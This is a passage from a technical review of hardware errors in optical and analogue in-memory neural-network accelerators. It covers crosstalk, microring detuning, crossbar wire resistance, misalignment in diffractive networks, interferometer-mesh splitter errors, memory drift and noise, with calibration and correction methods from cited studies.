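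To model crosstalk between pixels, researchers split each pixel into smaller cells, typically 3 by 3, and blur the phase pattern slightly before simulating the light. In *Accurate holographic light potentials using pixel crosstalk modelling* (2022), Schroff and colleagues fitted the blur on a real screen by showing random patterns and adjusting a simulation until its images matched the camera's. Modelling crosstalk this way cut the error of their light patterns about fivefold, though the benefit depended on the size of the target. Their calibration of the phase offset took about 7 minutes and 10 patterns, instead of 2.5 hours and roughly 20,000 patterns. They were making patterns for trapping atoms, not classifying images.

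Another approach is to correct the whole system on the bench. *Optical Mode Sorting with a Programmable Diffractive Neural Network* (2026) describes an SLM network that separates light beams by their shape. Its developers kept the trained pixel settings and tuned a few smooth corrections, such as tilt and focus, on the real device. This significantly narrowed the gap between simulation and experiment, but smooth corrections can't undo crosstalk between individual pixels.

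### Microrings

A microring's weight depends on its detuning Δ, the gap between the wavelength of the light and the wavelength that fits the ring. Chen, Najafi and colleagues, whose transformer hardware came up in the last section, describe the weight as

L = 1/[1 + (2Δ/Γ)²]

where Γ is the width of the curve at half its height, 1.2 nanometres for their rings. To store a weight they reverse the formula, Δ = (Γ/2)√(1/L − 1), and keep the resulting detunings in a lookup table. The effect of a tuning error depends strongly on the weight:

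| Intended weight | Detuning (nm) | Weight if the detuning is 0.1 nm too large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 1.04 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.09 |

The curve is flat at its peak and steep on its flank, so the tuning error hardly changes a weight of 1 but lowers a weight of 0.75 by more than 0.1. A noise model that ignores this shape can get the size of the weight errors wrong. One formula from Chen, Najafi and colleagues multiplies each weight by a random factor whose relative size is the tuning error divided by Γ. For a tuning error of 0.1 nanometres, it gives a weight error of 0.08 at a weight of 1 and 0.04 at 0.5, whereas the curve gives 0.03 and 0.08. Their other model avoids the problem by adding the tuning error to the detuning.

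The formula is also a simplification. *Comparative Robustness of Mach-Zehender and Microring Photonic Matrix Multipliers* (2026) gives the full expression for the share of light that passes a ring. At resonance, apart from a constant loss, this share is (a − r)²/(1 − ar)², where a is the fraction of the wave's strength that survives one trip around the ring and r is the fraction that stays in the channel where it meets the ring. The ring blocks the light completely only if a and r are equal. With a = 0.98 and r = 0.95, 19% still passes. Engineers therefore measure the range each ring can reach and scale the weights to fit.

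Heat from one ring shifts the resonance of its neighbours. *Eight-channel reconfigurable microring filters with tunable frequency, extinction ratio and bandwidth* (2010) reports measurements from a real chip in which tuning one ring's resonance by 1 nanometre shifted its neighbour's by 0.03 nanometres. Without a metal block to carry heat away, the shift rose to 0.1 nanometres, or 10% crosstalk, which is the error in the table above.

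This kind of crosstalk is easier to correct than the kind in liquid crystals, because the shifts add up. Suppose two rings need shifts of 1 and 0.5 nanometres, and each heater also shifts the other ring by 10% as much as its own. Setting the heaters to shift their own rings by 0.96 and 0.404 nanometres then gives both rings the shifts they need. For larger banks, engineers measure how much every heater shifts every ring and solve for all the settings at once. *Design and Control of a Photonic Neural Network Applied to High-Bandwidth Classification* (2018) describes a calibration of this kind, tested on a simulated pair of rings whose parameters were hidden from the calibration program.

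### Current and voltage in a crossbar

In the crossbar from the first section, 0.2 volts drives exactly twice as much current as 0.1 volts. Mehonic and Joksas note that real memory devices often deviate from this, especially those with high resistance. A common model makes the current proportional to sinh(V/V₀), a curve that is nearly straight at low voltages and then steepens. *GENIEx* (Chakraborty, Ali and colleagues, 2020) uses a V₀ of 0.25 volts. With that value, a device that is accurate at 0.1 volts carries 2.16 times as much current at 0.2 volts, and the score for A becomes 7.49 instead of 7.

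If every device's curve has the same shape, a lookup table at the input is enough to correct for it, and the converter sends 0.187 volts for an input of 2. If the shape changes with the stored conductance, no single voltage is right for every device on the row. Many designs avoid this problem by applying a fixed voltage and representing the input by how long it lasts, so that only one point on the curve matters. A more linear device would also help. In simulations of a layer from ResNet-50, an image classifier, the memory cell in *A self-heating electrochemical cell with nine decades of programmable linear resistance* (2025) allowed inputs to be sent as voltages without losing accuracy. However, the 8-bit converters for this use a lot of energy.

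### Wire resistance

The wires of a crossbar also resist current, and so take up some of the voltage meant for the devices. Engineers call this loss IR drop. Suppose each output wire in the example ends in an exaggerated resistance R of 1,000 ohms. The current becomes

actual current = ideal current/(1 + R·ΣG)

where ΣG is the sum of the conductances connected to the wire. The positive wire carries 10.28 microamps instead of 11 and the negative one 3.88 instead of 4, so the score for A is 6.40 instead of 7.

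Every device on the wire contributes to ΣG, so the effect of one weight depends on all the others. It can also depend on the other inputs. If the circuit disconnects rows whose input is zero, x₁ adds 7.69 microamps to the positive wire when x₂ is off and 7.48 microamps when x₂ is on.

If the devices obey Ohm's law and stay connected, the crossbar still multiplies by a matrix, but not the one its designers programmed. *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) explains that engineers can estimate the loss and program different conductances to make up for it. Mehonic and Joksas list physical remedies, including wider wires, smaller arrays and devices with higher resistance, though high-resistance devices tend to have more strongly bent curves.

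Inputs sent as pulses make the loss harder to predict because the pulses end at different times and the current keeps changing. In *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025), Luquin, Mackin and colleagues at IBM simulated a column of 512 PCM cells in full detail and found an output error of 2.54%, relative to the spread of the correct outputs. Their much faster model, which merges every 64 cells into one and recalculates the currents each nanosecond, gave an error of 2.51%. With wire resistance as the only circuit flaw, the faster model's error was 2.31%, so the wires caused most of the error.

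Simulations with the fast model tested two language models, BERT and ALBERT, on a yes-or-no task in which guessing scores 50%. Both had gone through hardware-aware training with random noise added to the weights. The models tolerated a little wire resistance, but accuracy fell rapidly towards 50% as it increased. Training with random noise did not prepare them well for this error, which engineers can calculate. Accuracy fell much less when the program rescaled each output by a factor measured on sample inputs.

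In *State-Dependent Memristor Dynamics for Device-Informed Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), a small simulated classifier also lost accuracy as wire resistance rose. It scored 93.3% with ideal wires, 60% or 73% (depending on the readout) at 0.1 ohms per wire segment, and 26.7% at 1 ohm. The test set had only 30 images, so each image accounts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy, and only the large drops mean much.

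*Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements on a real chip, a 16 by 16 array of flash-type memory cells. When two neighbouring rows were switched on together, the column carried less current than the sum of the currents measured with each row on alone. The main cause was electrical crosstalk, which was strongest between the closest rows. The amplifiers at the column ends also let the voltage sag, some more than others. A weight measured one row at a time therefore differs from the weight the array applies in use.

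Filippeschi and colleagues got the best estimates of the weights by measuring them with small images of digits, the kind of input the chip would later classify. With a model of an ideal array, the remaining error was about 3.1% of the signal. Adding crosstalk and voltage sag to the model reduced it to 1.5%. In simulations of larger networks, the two effects together raised the error rate by 15 percentage points on handwritten digits and 22 points on CIFAR-10, more than the sum of the increases each caused alone. Retraining with the measured model in the loop recovered the lost accuracy, again in simulation.

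### Learned models of a crossbar

An exact circuit simulation solves for the voltage at every crossing for every input, which takes too long for a whole image classifier. GENIEx replaces it with a small neural network, which Chakraborty and colleagues trained on simulations of crossbars of up to 64 by 64 devices with many combinations of voltages and conductances. For a 64 by 64 crossbar, the network takes the 64 voltages and 4,096 conductances as inputs and predicts the ratio of the ideal current to the actual one on each output wire. They chose the ratio because networks of this kind are poor at multiplying their inputs together. The program computes the ideal current with ordinary arithmetic and divides it by the predicted ratio to estimate the actual current.

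The predictions had about 7 times less error at 0.25 volts, and 13 times less at 0.5 volts, than a formula that includes only the resistance of wires and connections. In simulations of a classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, 64 by 64 crossbars lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy and 16 by 16 crossbars lost at most 1. The resistance-only formula overstated the loss on the larger crossbars by about 12 points because it leaves out the devices' nonlinear response curves, which raise the current and partly offset the drop caused by the wires. In the small example, the curves move the score for A to 7.49 and the wires move it to 6.40.

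GENIEx was trained on circuit simulations, not chip measurements, so it reproduces any errors in the simulator's device model. Those errors can affect later studies that used GENIEx to simulate adversarial attacks, such as *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (Tao, Roy and colleagues, 2021). *LASANA* (2025) takes a similar approach and runs up to 1,000 times faster than circuit simulation, with less than 2% error in the circuit's behaviour.

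### Training with the bent curve

A network can also learn to compensate for a nonlinear device. Lin, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *ReRAM-aware Model Finetuning addressing I-V Non-linearity and Retention Errors*, worked on resistive memory, whose devices store a weight in a thin conducting filament. They started from curves measured on real devices and replaced each input x with

f(x) = s·sinh(x/s)

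where s sets how much of the curve the inputs use. An input of 4 becomes 7.25 with s = 2 but only 4.17 with s = 8. A large s keeps the inputs on the nearly straight part of the curve, but the signals are then smaller and noise does more damage. Lin and colleagues chose the s that cost each network about 10% of its accuracy, then recovered the loss by fine-tuning, a short round of further training. The table gives simulated results, as accuracy on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) or as a score out of 100 on a question-answering test.

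| Network | Digital | Bent curve, after fine-tuning | Also with 20 hours of conductance change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.76 | 70.28 | 70.12 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 72.20 | 72.86 | 72.87 |
| MobileNetV3-large | 74.28 | 74.01 | 73.89 |
| MobileNetV3-small | 67.21 | 66.50 | 65.64 |
| MobileBERT (questions) | 78.84 | 78.44 | 78.25 |
| TinyBERT (questions) | 77.09 | 76.57 | 76.60 |

The nonlinear response curve alone lowers accuracy by at most 0.71 points after fine-tuning. ResNet-18 and DeiT-Tiny were more accurate than their digital versions, perhaps because they had 50 extra passes through the training data. The simulation is less demanding than a real array, however. It applies one curve to the inputs before the weights, which is exact only if every device's curve has the same shape, and it leaves out wire resistance and differences between devices.

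## Misalignment, fabrication error and drift

Calibration corrects one device in the state it was in when engineers measured it. Other copies of the same design have slightly different layer positions and light channel widths, and every copy changes with temperature and age. Engineers can calibrate each copy, but the work grows with the number of copies. They can also look for one network that tolerates the whole range of errors, but this usually lowers accuracy on a device without those errors.

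### Why a small shift breaks a diffractive network

Each pixel of a diffractive layer has to delay the light that arrives at a specific point. Suppose four beams reach a layer with phases of 0, 90, 0 and 180 degrees, and training has set the pixels to add 0, 270, 0 and 180 degrees. Every beam then leaves with a total phase of 0 or 360 degrees, so the waves add up to a strength of 4 at the detector and a brightness of 4², or 16.

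If the layer slides sideways by one pixel, the beams meet the settings 270, 0, 180 and 0 (the last from the next pixel along), and the totals become 270, 90, 180 and 180 degrees. The first two waves cancel, the other two have a combined strength of 2, and the brightness falls to 4. The loss grows with the number of pixels, because N waves with unrelated phases typically have a combined strength of only √N, compared with N when they are in step. The missing light lands elsewhere, possibly on the detector of another class.

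Moving a layer along the beam does less harm than moving it sideways. A sideways move of δ changes the path length of light travelling at an angle θ by δ·sin θ. A move of δ along the beam lengthens all paths by nearly the same amount, which doesn't affect the brightness, and leaves path-length differences of only δ(1 − cos θ). At 30 degrees, this is 0.13δ, compared with 0.50δ for the sideways move.

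### Training with random shifts

Mengu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Misalignment Resilient Diffractive Optical Networks*, simulated a network of five layers of 200 by 200 pixels, spaced 40 wavelengths apart. For every batch of training images, the program moved each layer to a new random position within a chosen range, so the pixel settings could not depend on one exact arrangement. It also chose new random positions for each of the 10,000 test images, so the accuracies are averages over many misaligned devices, and a single device could do better or worse.

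After ordinary training, the network classified 97.77% of handwritten digits correctly when perfectly aligned. The table gives its simulated accuracy when each layer could move by up to a given number of pixels in either sideways direction. One pixel is 0.53 wavelengths wide.

| Largest shift | Ordinary training | Training with shifts of up to the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | under 93% | 96.91% |
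| 4 pixels | 38.40% | 94.44% |
| 16 pixels | 12.8% | 67.53% |

The network trained for shifts of up to 4 pixels scored 96.1% with perfect alignment, only 1.67 percentage points below the ordinary network. Shifts along the beam did less harm. The ordinary network still scored 94.88% when they reached 2.4 wavelengths, slightly more than 4 pixels, and training with such shifts raised this to 97.39%. Adding a small electronic layer behind the detectors raised accuracy at 16 pixels from 67.53% to 79.6%. The layer has only 110 trainable parameters, but it can learn which combinations of detector signals correspond to each class.

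Mengu and colleagues also tested real devices. They 3D-printed an ordinary network and a shift-trained one for terahertz waves with a wavelength of 0.75 millimetres, moved the third layer to 12 wrong positions and showed each network six printed digits at each position. The ordinary network got 23 of the 72 combinations wrong and the shift-trained one got 2 wrong. The difference is large, but the test moved only one layer and used only digits that both networks had classified correctly, with above-average contrast, in simulation. Making the network tolerant of shifts also reduced its accuracy more in the printed design than in the first simulations. With perfect alignment, the shift-trained network had a simulated accuracy of 89.5%, against 97.19% for the ordinary one.

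The same design would need much finer mechanical precision for visible light, because four pixels are 1.6 millimetres wide at the terahertz wavelength but only 1.1 micrometres for green light.

Later simulations also found that training with simulated errors works. *ReDON* (2026) describes a five-layer network with 400-nanometre pixels that classifies pictures of clothing. This training slightly reduced the network's error-free accuracy, to 92.9%, but kept accuracy at 91 to 92% across the tested ranges of layer shift, readout noise and fabrication error. *Metasurface-empowered freely-arrangeable multi-task diffractive neural networks with weighted training* (2025) describes a simulated network whose layers can be stacked in different orders. Displacing one layer did more harm when it came first than when it came last, because the later layers could amplify the error.

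In the same simulations, random phase errors with a standard deviation of 54 degrees reduced accuracy by less than 5 points. Errors of that size leave only about 41% of the light where the designer intended, the same share as a two-level pattern. The errors were independent from pixel to pixel, so they probably spread the remaining light thinly over all the detectors and seldom changed which one was brightest. A shift moves the whole pattern together and can reduce accuracy more.

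A designer can also avoid misalignment between layers by using a single layer. Wang, Zhu and Fu (2025), in *All Optical Classification Surpasses Cascaded Diffractive Networks through Dual Wavelength Differential Modulation*, propose a design that uses two colours of light to make up for the missing layers. The detector still has to be in the right place. *Robust class-gated single-pixel diffractive optical neural network with random-aberration-aware training* (2026) found that accuracy fell sharply when the detection region moved off its axis. In the experiments, the array of tiny mirrors that displayed the images also introduced a fixed distortion in the phase of the light. A network trained without this distortion classified 86% of digits correctly on the real system, and one trained with the measured distortion classified 92%. Both scored 95% in simulation.

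### Aligning two screens with a camera

SLMs have an advantage over printed layers because software can shift the displayed pattern without moving the screen. *A practical guide to the alignment of defocused spatial light modulators* (Nœtinger, Tuuva and Fleury, 2026) describes a procedure for a system in which lenses project one screen, which sets the light's brightness, onto a second, which sets its phase. The system processes 100 images at once in a 10 by 10 grid, and each image must meet the same phase pattern in the same relative position.

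1. Put a camera where the second screen will go, display a circle of known size on the first, and adjust the lenses until the pixel sizes of the two screens match.
2. Mount the second screen and line up test patterns by eye. A sharp edge between two phase settings scatters light, so the camera sees it as a dark line even though the screen hardly changes the brightness.
3. Display a disk in each grid position on the first screen. A program finds the centres of the disks in the camera image.
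4. Display rings on the second screen, which appear as dark disks, and find their centres.
5. Shift the patterns by the difference and repeat from step 3.

The automatic part converges in about five rounds, which take less than a minute. Nœtinger and colleagues measured the result by showing the same random phase pattern in all 100 positions and comparing the light patterns on the camera. The average offset fell from 2.5 pixels to 0.8. On the real system, accuracy on handwritten digits was about 85% with the procedure and about 30% without it.

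These figures show how much alignment between channels matters, but they are not the accuracy of a purely optical classifier. Nœtinger and colleagues did the learning in digital layers that apply the same weights to the camera images from all 100 positions, so they could not compensate for differences between channels. After alignment, accuracy still ranged from 79% to 86% across channels.

### How errors build up in an interferometer mesh

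Beam splitters carry out the two mixing steps in each interferometer. They should divide the light 50:50, but manufacturing errors change the ratio. *Hardware error correction for programmable photonics* (Bandyopadhyay, Hamerly and Englund, 2021) gives the typical error across a wafer as about 2 percentage points, and 1.2 in the best process it cites.

In a standard mesh with N inputs, light passes through up to N interferometers in a row. Independent errors partly cancel, so their combined size grows with the square root of their number. If σ is the typical splitter error, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues calculate the average relative error of the resulting matrix as

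ε ≈ σ√(2(N − 1))

With σ = 0.02, the error is 22% for 64 inputs and 45% for 256.

*Design of optical neural networks with component imprecisions* (Fang, Manipatruni and colleagues, 2019) simulates the effect of such errors on two classifiers of handwritten digits. GridNet uses standard meshes, which are 256 interferometers deep, connect only neighbouring channels and can produce any rotation matrix. FFTNet copies the wiring of the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm that combines distant values early. Its meshes are only 8 interferometers deep but cannot produce every rotation matrix.

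Without errors, GridNet's accuracy was 97.8% and FFTNet's was 94.8%. Fang and colleagues added random errors to every phase and splitter and averaged the accuracy over 20 simulated chips at each error level. With phase errors of 0.01 radians and splitter errors of 1%, which they consider realistic, GridNet was less accurate than FFTNet. As the errors rose towards 0.02 radians and 2%, GridNet's accuracy fell below 50% while FFTNet's hardly changed.

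Depth explains only part of the difference, because the Fourier wiring still gave matrices closer to the intended ones when Fang and colleagues compared meshes of equal depth. Channel order also mattered. A program normally splits a weight matrix into two meshes separated by a row of attenuators, sorted from most to least transparent. Most of the light then passes through a few channels, and errors near those channels do the most harm. Shuffling the attenuators, and rearranging the meshes to match, leaves the ideal matrix unchanged, and it made GridNet more tolerant of errors.

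### Correcting the mesh

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues correct each chip instead. Engineers measure the errors α and β of the two splitters in every interferometer once, using detectors at the outputs of the chip, and store them in a table. For any matrix, a program calculates the ideal settings θ (which controls how the light divides) and φ (the phase at the input), then replaces them with settings that give the same result on the imperfect interferometer. The new θ is

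θ′ = 2·arcsin √[(sin²(θ/2) − sin²(α + β)) / (cos²(α − β) − sin²(α + β))]

The correction to φ can be large even when both splitters are close to 50:50. In an interferometer with two 52:48 splitters, α and β are both 0.02. If the ideal θ is 1 radian, the corrected θ is 0.997 and φ changes by 0.07 radians. If the ideal θ is 0.1, the corrected θ is 0.06 and φ changes by 0.93 radians, or 53 degrees.

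An ideal θ below 0.08 has no solution in this example, because the imperfect splitters always leak some light out of the wrong exit. Large meshes need many settings near zero, since much of the light has to cross the whole mesh. With 2% splitter errors, the formulas of Bandyopadhyay and colleagues imply that about 2% of the interferometers are beyond full correction in a mesh with 64 inputs and about 7% in one with 256. The remaining matrix error is

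ε ≈ σ²√(2(N² − 1)/3)

After correction, the matrix error grows in proportion to the number of inputs. This is faster than the uncorrected error grows, but the corrected error starts much lower. At 2% splitter error, correction reduces the matrix error 11-fold for 64 inputs and 5-fold for 256.

In simulations of two-layer digit classifiers, accuracy without correction fell below 90% at a splitter error of about 3%. With correction, it fell below 90% only at errors above 6%, and a 4% error reduced it by less than one percentage point. The uncorrected networks tolerated more error than GridNet did, probably because each layer used one mesh instead of two and the simulations included no separate phase errors.

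Hamerly, Bandyopadhyay and Englund (2022), in *Asymptotically Fault-Tolerant Programmable Photonics*, added a third splitter in front of the interferometer. Some settings remain unreachable, but these are now combinations of splitting and phase that large meshes rarely need. The table gives the paper's formulas for the average matrix error, with values for a splitter error of 2%.

| Design | Matrix error | 64 inputs | 256 inputs |
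|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, uncorrected | σ√(2N) | 23% | 45% |
| Standard, corrected | (2/3)Nσ² | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Three splitters, corrected | 8σ²√(2(ln N − 1.37)/N) | 0.09% | 0.06% |

The error of the three-splitter design falls as the mesh grows. With 64 inputs, the chance that a randomly chosen matrix can be programmed exactly is about 66%, compared with practically zero in a standard mesh. In simulated digit classification, splitter errors of up to 10 to 15% did not reduce accuracy. The design takes up about 1.2 times the area of a standard mesh and needs no extra phase shifters.

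The formulas assume random matrices, but Fang and colleagues found that trained weights follow the expected pattern of settings only roughly, so the benefit for a real classifier could differ. The correction also covers only splitter errors, and a heater whose phase has drifted must be measured again.

### Trimming microrings

A microring is more sensitive to manufacturing errors than an interferometer, because a one-nanometre error in its dimensions can shift its resonant wavelength by several nanometres. Jayatilleka, Frish and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Fabrication Trimming of Silicon Photonic Ring Resonators at Wafer-Scale*, measured rings of the same design at 58 places on a 300-millimetre wafer. Their resonances spread over more than 6.8 nanometres, the full spacing between one resonance of a ring and the next.

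To correct this, they implanted germanium into a short section of each ring, which damages the silicon crystal and changes how fast light travels through it. A heater above the ring then repaired some of the damage at 450 to 600 °C, which moved the resonance towards shorter wavelengths. An automated system applied a heat pulse, let the ring cool, measured the resonance and chose the length of the next pulse. After an average of 26 seconds of heating per ring, all measured resonances were within 0.032 nanometres of the target. One ring showed no appreciable further shift after 15 hours at about 300 °C, so the correction seems to be permanent.

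Chen, Najafi and colleagues convert such shifts into relative weight errors with the formula from the last section, which divides them by 1.2 nanometres. They assume a spread of about 1 nanometre before trimming, which gives an error of about 0.8. The wafer measurements show a wider spread, probably because rings on one chip differ less than rings across a wafer. After trimming, they assume a remaining variation of 0.05 to 0.1 nanometres, which gives an error of 0.05 to 0.1.

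The simulations show how hardware errors affect image classifiers that were not trained to handle them. All the simulations except those in the first row also include errors from heat and laser fluctuations.

| Relative weight error from fabrication | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 97.91% | 86.14% |
| 0.05 | 97.25% | 85.16% |
| 0.10 | 96.78% | 84.84% |
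| 0.20 | 93.75% | 82.49% |
| 0.40 | 50.70% | 65.89% |

At the error levels expected after trimming, the classifiers lose only 1 or 2 points. Trimming does not protect them from temperature changes, however. Jayatilleka and colleagues measured a shift of 0.063 nanometres per degree Celsius, about twice their trimming tolerance. On the response curve from the last section, a one-degree change would move a weight of 0.75 to 0.68 or 0.82, depending on the direction.

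### Drift in phase-change memory

A PCM device stores its weight in a material that is partly crystalline and partly glassy. After programming, the atoms in the glassy part slowly settle, and the conductance falls. The usual description is a power law,

G(t) = G(t₀)·(t/t₀)^(−ν)

where t₀ is the time of the first reading after programming and ν sets the speed of the drift.

Let t₀ be one minute and assume, for illustration, that ν is 0.05. A year has 525,600 minutes, and 525,600^(−0.05) is 0.52, so the device keeps 52% of its conductance after a year. It loses 30% in the first day and a further 18 percentage points over the rest of the year.

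In the crossbar from the first section, the pair of conductances that stores the weight 3 falls from 40 and 10 microsiemens to 20.7 and 5.2, so it now represents 1.55. All the other weights shrink by the same factor. The score for A falls from 7 to 3.6 and the score for B from 2 to 1.0, so the classifier still picks A. In a deeper network, the shrinkage changes some answers because later layers add fixed offsets and apply nonlinear functions designed for full-size signals.

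Multiplying every output by 1/0.52 restores the scores. Engineers can find this factor by applying a known test input after programming and again later, then comparing the currents. One factor per array or layer is enough if all the devices drift equally, but in practice they don't. Suppose the device at 40 microsiemens has a ν of 0.06 instead of 0.05. After a year and the same rescaling, its weight is 2.5 instead of 3, and the score for A is 6.0. Rescaling also amplifies the noise from reading the weakened currents.

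Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, reduce the error that remains after rescaling by mixing the weights before storing them. The largest weight in an array determines how many microsiemens represent a weight of 1, so one very large weight turns every conductance error into a larger weight error. Mixing makes the weights more even in size. For example, the weights 4 and 0 can be replaced by their sum and difference, each divided by √2, which are both about 2.83. The array computes with the mixed weights, and a digital circuit then undoes the mixing, which adds less than 1% to the number of operations.

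In simulations by Karfakis and Gupta, the image classifier ViT-B/16 scored 84.5% on ImageNet in exact arithmetic. On simulated arrays of resistive memory (ReRAM) with 6-bit output converters, it scored 37.4% one day after programming. Mixing the weights and subtracting the average input raised this to 82.9%. These losses include converter and programming errors as well as drift. To isolate the effect of time, Karfakis and Gupta calibrated simulated arrays one second after programming and left them alone for five days. Vision models that used their method lost at most 1.7 percentage points of accuracy over that period, on both phase-change memory (PCM) and ReRAM.

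An older method recalculates the averages that a network uses to normalise its signals. When calibrated only once, it left another classifier, ResNet-50, with 7.2% accuracy on PCM after five days. Even when recalibrated at the time of use, it was 5.2 points less accurate than mixing the weights.

Reprogramming returns every device to its target and removes the differences between devices, but it also introduces new programming errors and restarts the fast early phase of drift. With the assumed ν of 0.05, an array reprogrammed daily still loses 30% of its conductance before each refresh, whereas an array left to drift loses only another 3% on the second day. It can therefore make sense to let an array settle before calibrating it, and to reprogram only when rescaling is no longer enough.

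Drift-aware training can also recover some of the lost accuracy. *Drift-Resilient PCM-Based Analog In-Memory Computing for Tactile Sensing* (2026) applied a drift model to a classifier that estimates how hard someone is touching a robot. Drift-aware training raised its accuracy after one year from 86.87% to 88.03%, recovering 22.4% of the accuracy lost to drift. The one-year loss roughly doubled when an analogue array also computed the classifier's input features, which favours keeping some of the network digital.

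Other types of memory drift differently. *VeRA+* (2026) models resistive memory with an average conductance that rises by 0.089·log(t) microsiemens, with t in seconds, whatever the stored value. Subtracting the conductances of two paired devices cancels this rise. The spread between devices also grows with time, from 0.41 microsiemens at one second, and neither subtraction nor scaling by a common factor can remove it. Floating-gate memory, the type in flash drives, stores electric charge that leaks away over days. *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy* (2026) simulates two remedies: adjusting the voltage used to read the cells and recalculating the normalisation averages.

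### How often to recalibrate, and what it costs

Splitter ratios and the positions of printed layers stay nearly fixed, so one careful measurement of each copy of the device can be enough. Phases, ring resonances and conductances change over time, so engineers have to keep measuring them.

Even the initial calibration of an interferometer mesh takes many measurements. Rahbardar Mojaver, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing the programming challenges of practical interferometric mesh based optical processors*, estimate that sweeping a typical heater through a full turn of phase takes 400. Stray light from other parts of the mesh disturbs these measurements. Stray light with a tenth of the signal's power can cause a phase error of 32 degrees, and a simulated digit classifier with errors of that size lost about 25% of its accuracy. Averaging over the phase of the stray light removes most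 of the error but requires 1,600 measurements per heater. A mesh with 64 inputs has 2,016 interferometers, so measuring one heater in each this way takes about 3.2 million measurements.

Drift forces engineers to repeat part of this work. *Local Variance-Based Calibration of Programmable Photonic Interferometer Meshes* (2026) notes that uncontrolled phase drift can substantially degrade a mesh, and that a widely used calibration method isolates and measures one interferometer at a time. Rahbardar Mojaver and colleagues propose adding interferometers at the edges of the mesh so that light can reach each interferometer in the mesh without interference from the others. For a 10 by 10 mesh whose weights change 2,000 times a second, they estimate that the easier programming improves total energy efficiency by 83%.

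Retuning microrings seems to take little energy and time by comparison. Chen, Najafi and colleagues estimate that an electrical correction after every fifth tuning step adds about 20% to the energy and time spent on tuning. Tuning takes less than 5% of the total, so the corrections add less than 1% overall. The estimate is for a simulated processor and doesn't show whether one correction in five steps is enough when the temperature changes quickly.

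The work needed to correct errors in memory arrays depends mostly on whether rescaling is enough. Measuring a scale factor takes a few multiplications with test inputs, whereas reprogramming an IBM chip of the kind that Lammie and colleagues used would mean rewriting about 16.8 million phase-change memory (PCM) devices.

Some errors also change during training. Nœtinger and colleagues cut a training run from about four days to one hour by processing 100 images at a time, and they suggest this also makes the system less sensitive to heat and vibration.

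### Copies of a digital chip

Digital parts vary as well. Transistors on the same chip switch at slightly different voltages, and the cells of a computer's main memory lose their charge within a second or so. Because each cell holds only a 0 or a 1, the memory circuit can read it before the charge is lost and write the exact value back. Reprogramming a PCM device cannot restore its value exactly.

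Bandyopadhyay and colleagues compare optical meshes with field-programmable gate arrays, digital chips that users can rewire with software. The software treats every logic gate as ideal and loads the same design onto every chip without measuring any of them. A digital classifier rounds the same way on every copy and, unless the hardware fails, still does so a year later, so one accuracy test covers all the copies. A physical classifier needs a test for each copy, and another whenever drift may have changed it.

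## Random noise during computation

The devices in analogue and optical hardware add new random noise to every multiplication, so a classifier can label the same image differently on two runs. Calibration can't remove this noise because it changes from one input to the next. Engineers can make the signal stronger, read it several times, or choose a network that tolerates the fluctuations. How much each remedy helps depends on the source of the noise.

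### How each source grows with the signal

Heat keeps the electrons in every resistor moving at random, and this produces a small fluctuating current even without a signal. Its root-mean-square size is

√(4kTB/R)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, B the bandwidth (roughly, how fast the circuit reads) and R the resistance. A readout circuit with a 10,000-ohm resistor and a bandwidth of 100 megahertz has about 13 nanoamps of this thermal noise at room temperature. That is 0.2% of the 7 microamps that represent the score for A in the small crossbar example. Reading 100 times faster makes the noise ten times larger, or 1.8% of the score.

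Electronic amplifiers and converters also add noise that doesn't depend on the signal. An analogue-to-digital converter holds each voltage on a small capacitor while measuring it, and heat disturbs that voltage by √(kT/C), where C is the capacitance. With 10 femtofarads, the noise is 0.64 millivolts, more than two steps of a 12-bit converter with a 1-volt range. A larger capacitor reduces this noise but takes more energy to charge.

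Shot noise arises because light arrives in separate photons. If a detector receives N photons on average, the actual count varies by about √N, so 10,000 photons give an error of 1% and 100 photons give 10%. Optical amplifiers cause noise that grows in the same way, because they emit some random light that interferes with the signal and makes it fluctuate.

The brightness of a laser also fluctuates by a certain fraction of its power, so doubling the power doubles the noise.

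Fluctuations in memory devices also grow with the signal. A defect in the device can trap an electron and later release it, making the conductance jump between two values, which is called random telegraph noise. If the 40-microsiemens device in the example drops to 38, the weight of 3 becomes 2.8 and the score for A falls from 7 to 6.6. Many defects with different switching speeds produce 1/f noise, which is strongest at low frequencies. In both cases the read voltage multiplies the conductance error, so a larger voltage doesn't improve the signal-to-noise ratio.

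Independent noise sources add as squares. For an optical signal P, the total noise is therefore

√(a² + b²P + c²P²)

where a stands for the constant sources, b for shot and optical amplifier noise, and c for laser noise. The table uses illustrative values of a = 1, b = 0.3 and c = 0.01.

| Signal | Constant noise | Shot and amplifier noise | Laser noise | Total, relative to signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
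| 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 13.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.5 | 10 | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 30 | 100 | 1.04% |

More light helps a lot at first, but the total can never fall below the laser's 1%.

Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues (2026), in *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores*, calculated how noise and interference limit optical chips that send many wavelengths through the same parts. Interference between neighbouring wavelengths sets a limit that extra power can't raise. For 4-bit precision, the number of wavelengths times the symbol rate must stay below about 1.1 terahertz, which allows 44 wavelengths at 25 billion symbols per second. With today's parts, the chips reach another limit first, because the optical amplifiers saturate before they can deliver enough light. Receiver noise then limits the precision up to 4 bits, and amplifier noise limits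 it beyond that. The most efficient designs would perform 3.9 trillion operations per second per watt at 2 bits and 1.4 trillion at 4 bits. These results come from a model, and nobody has built the designs.

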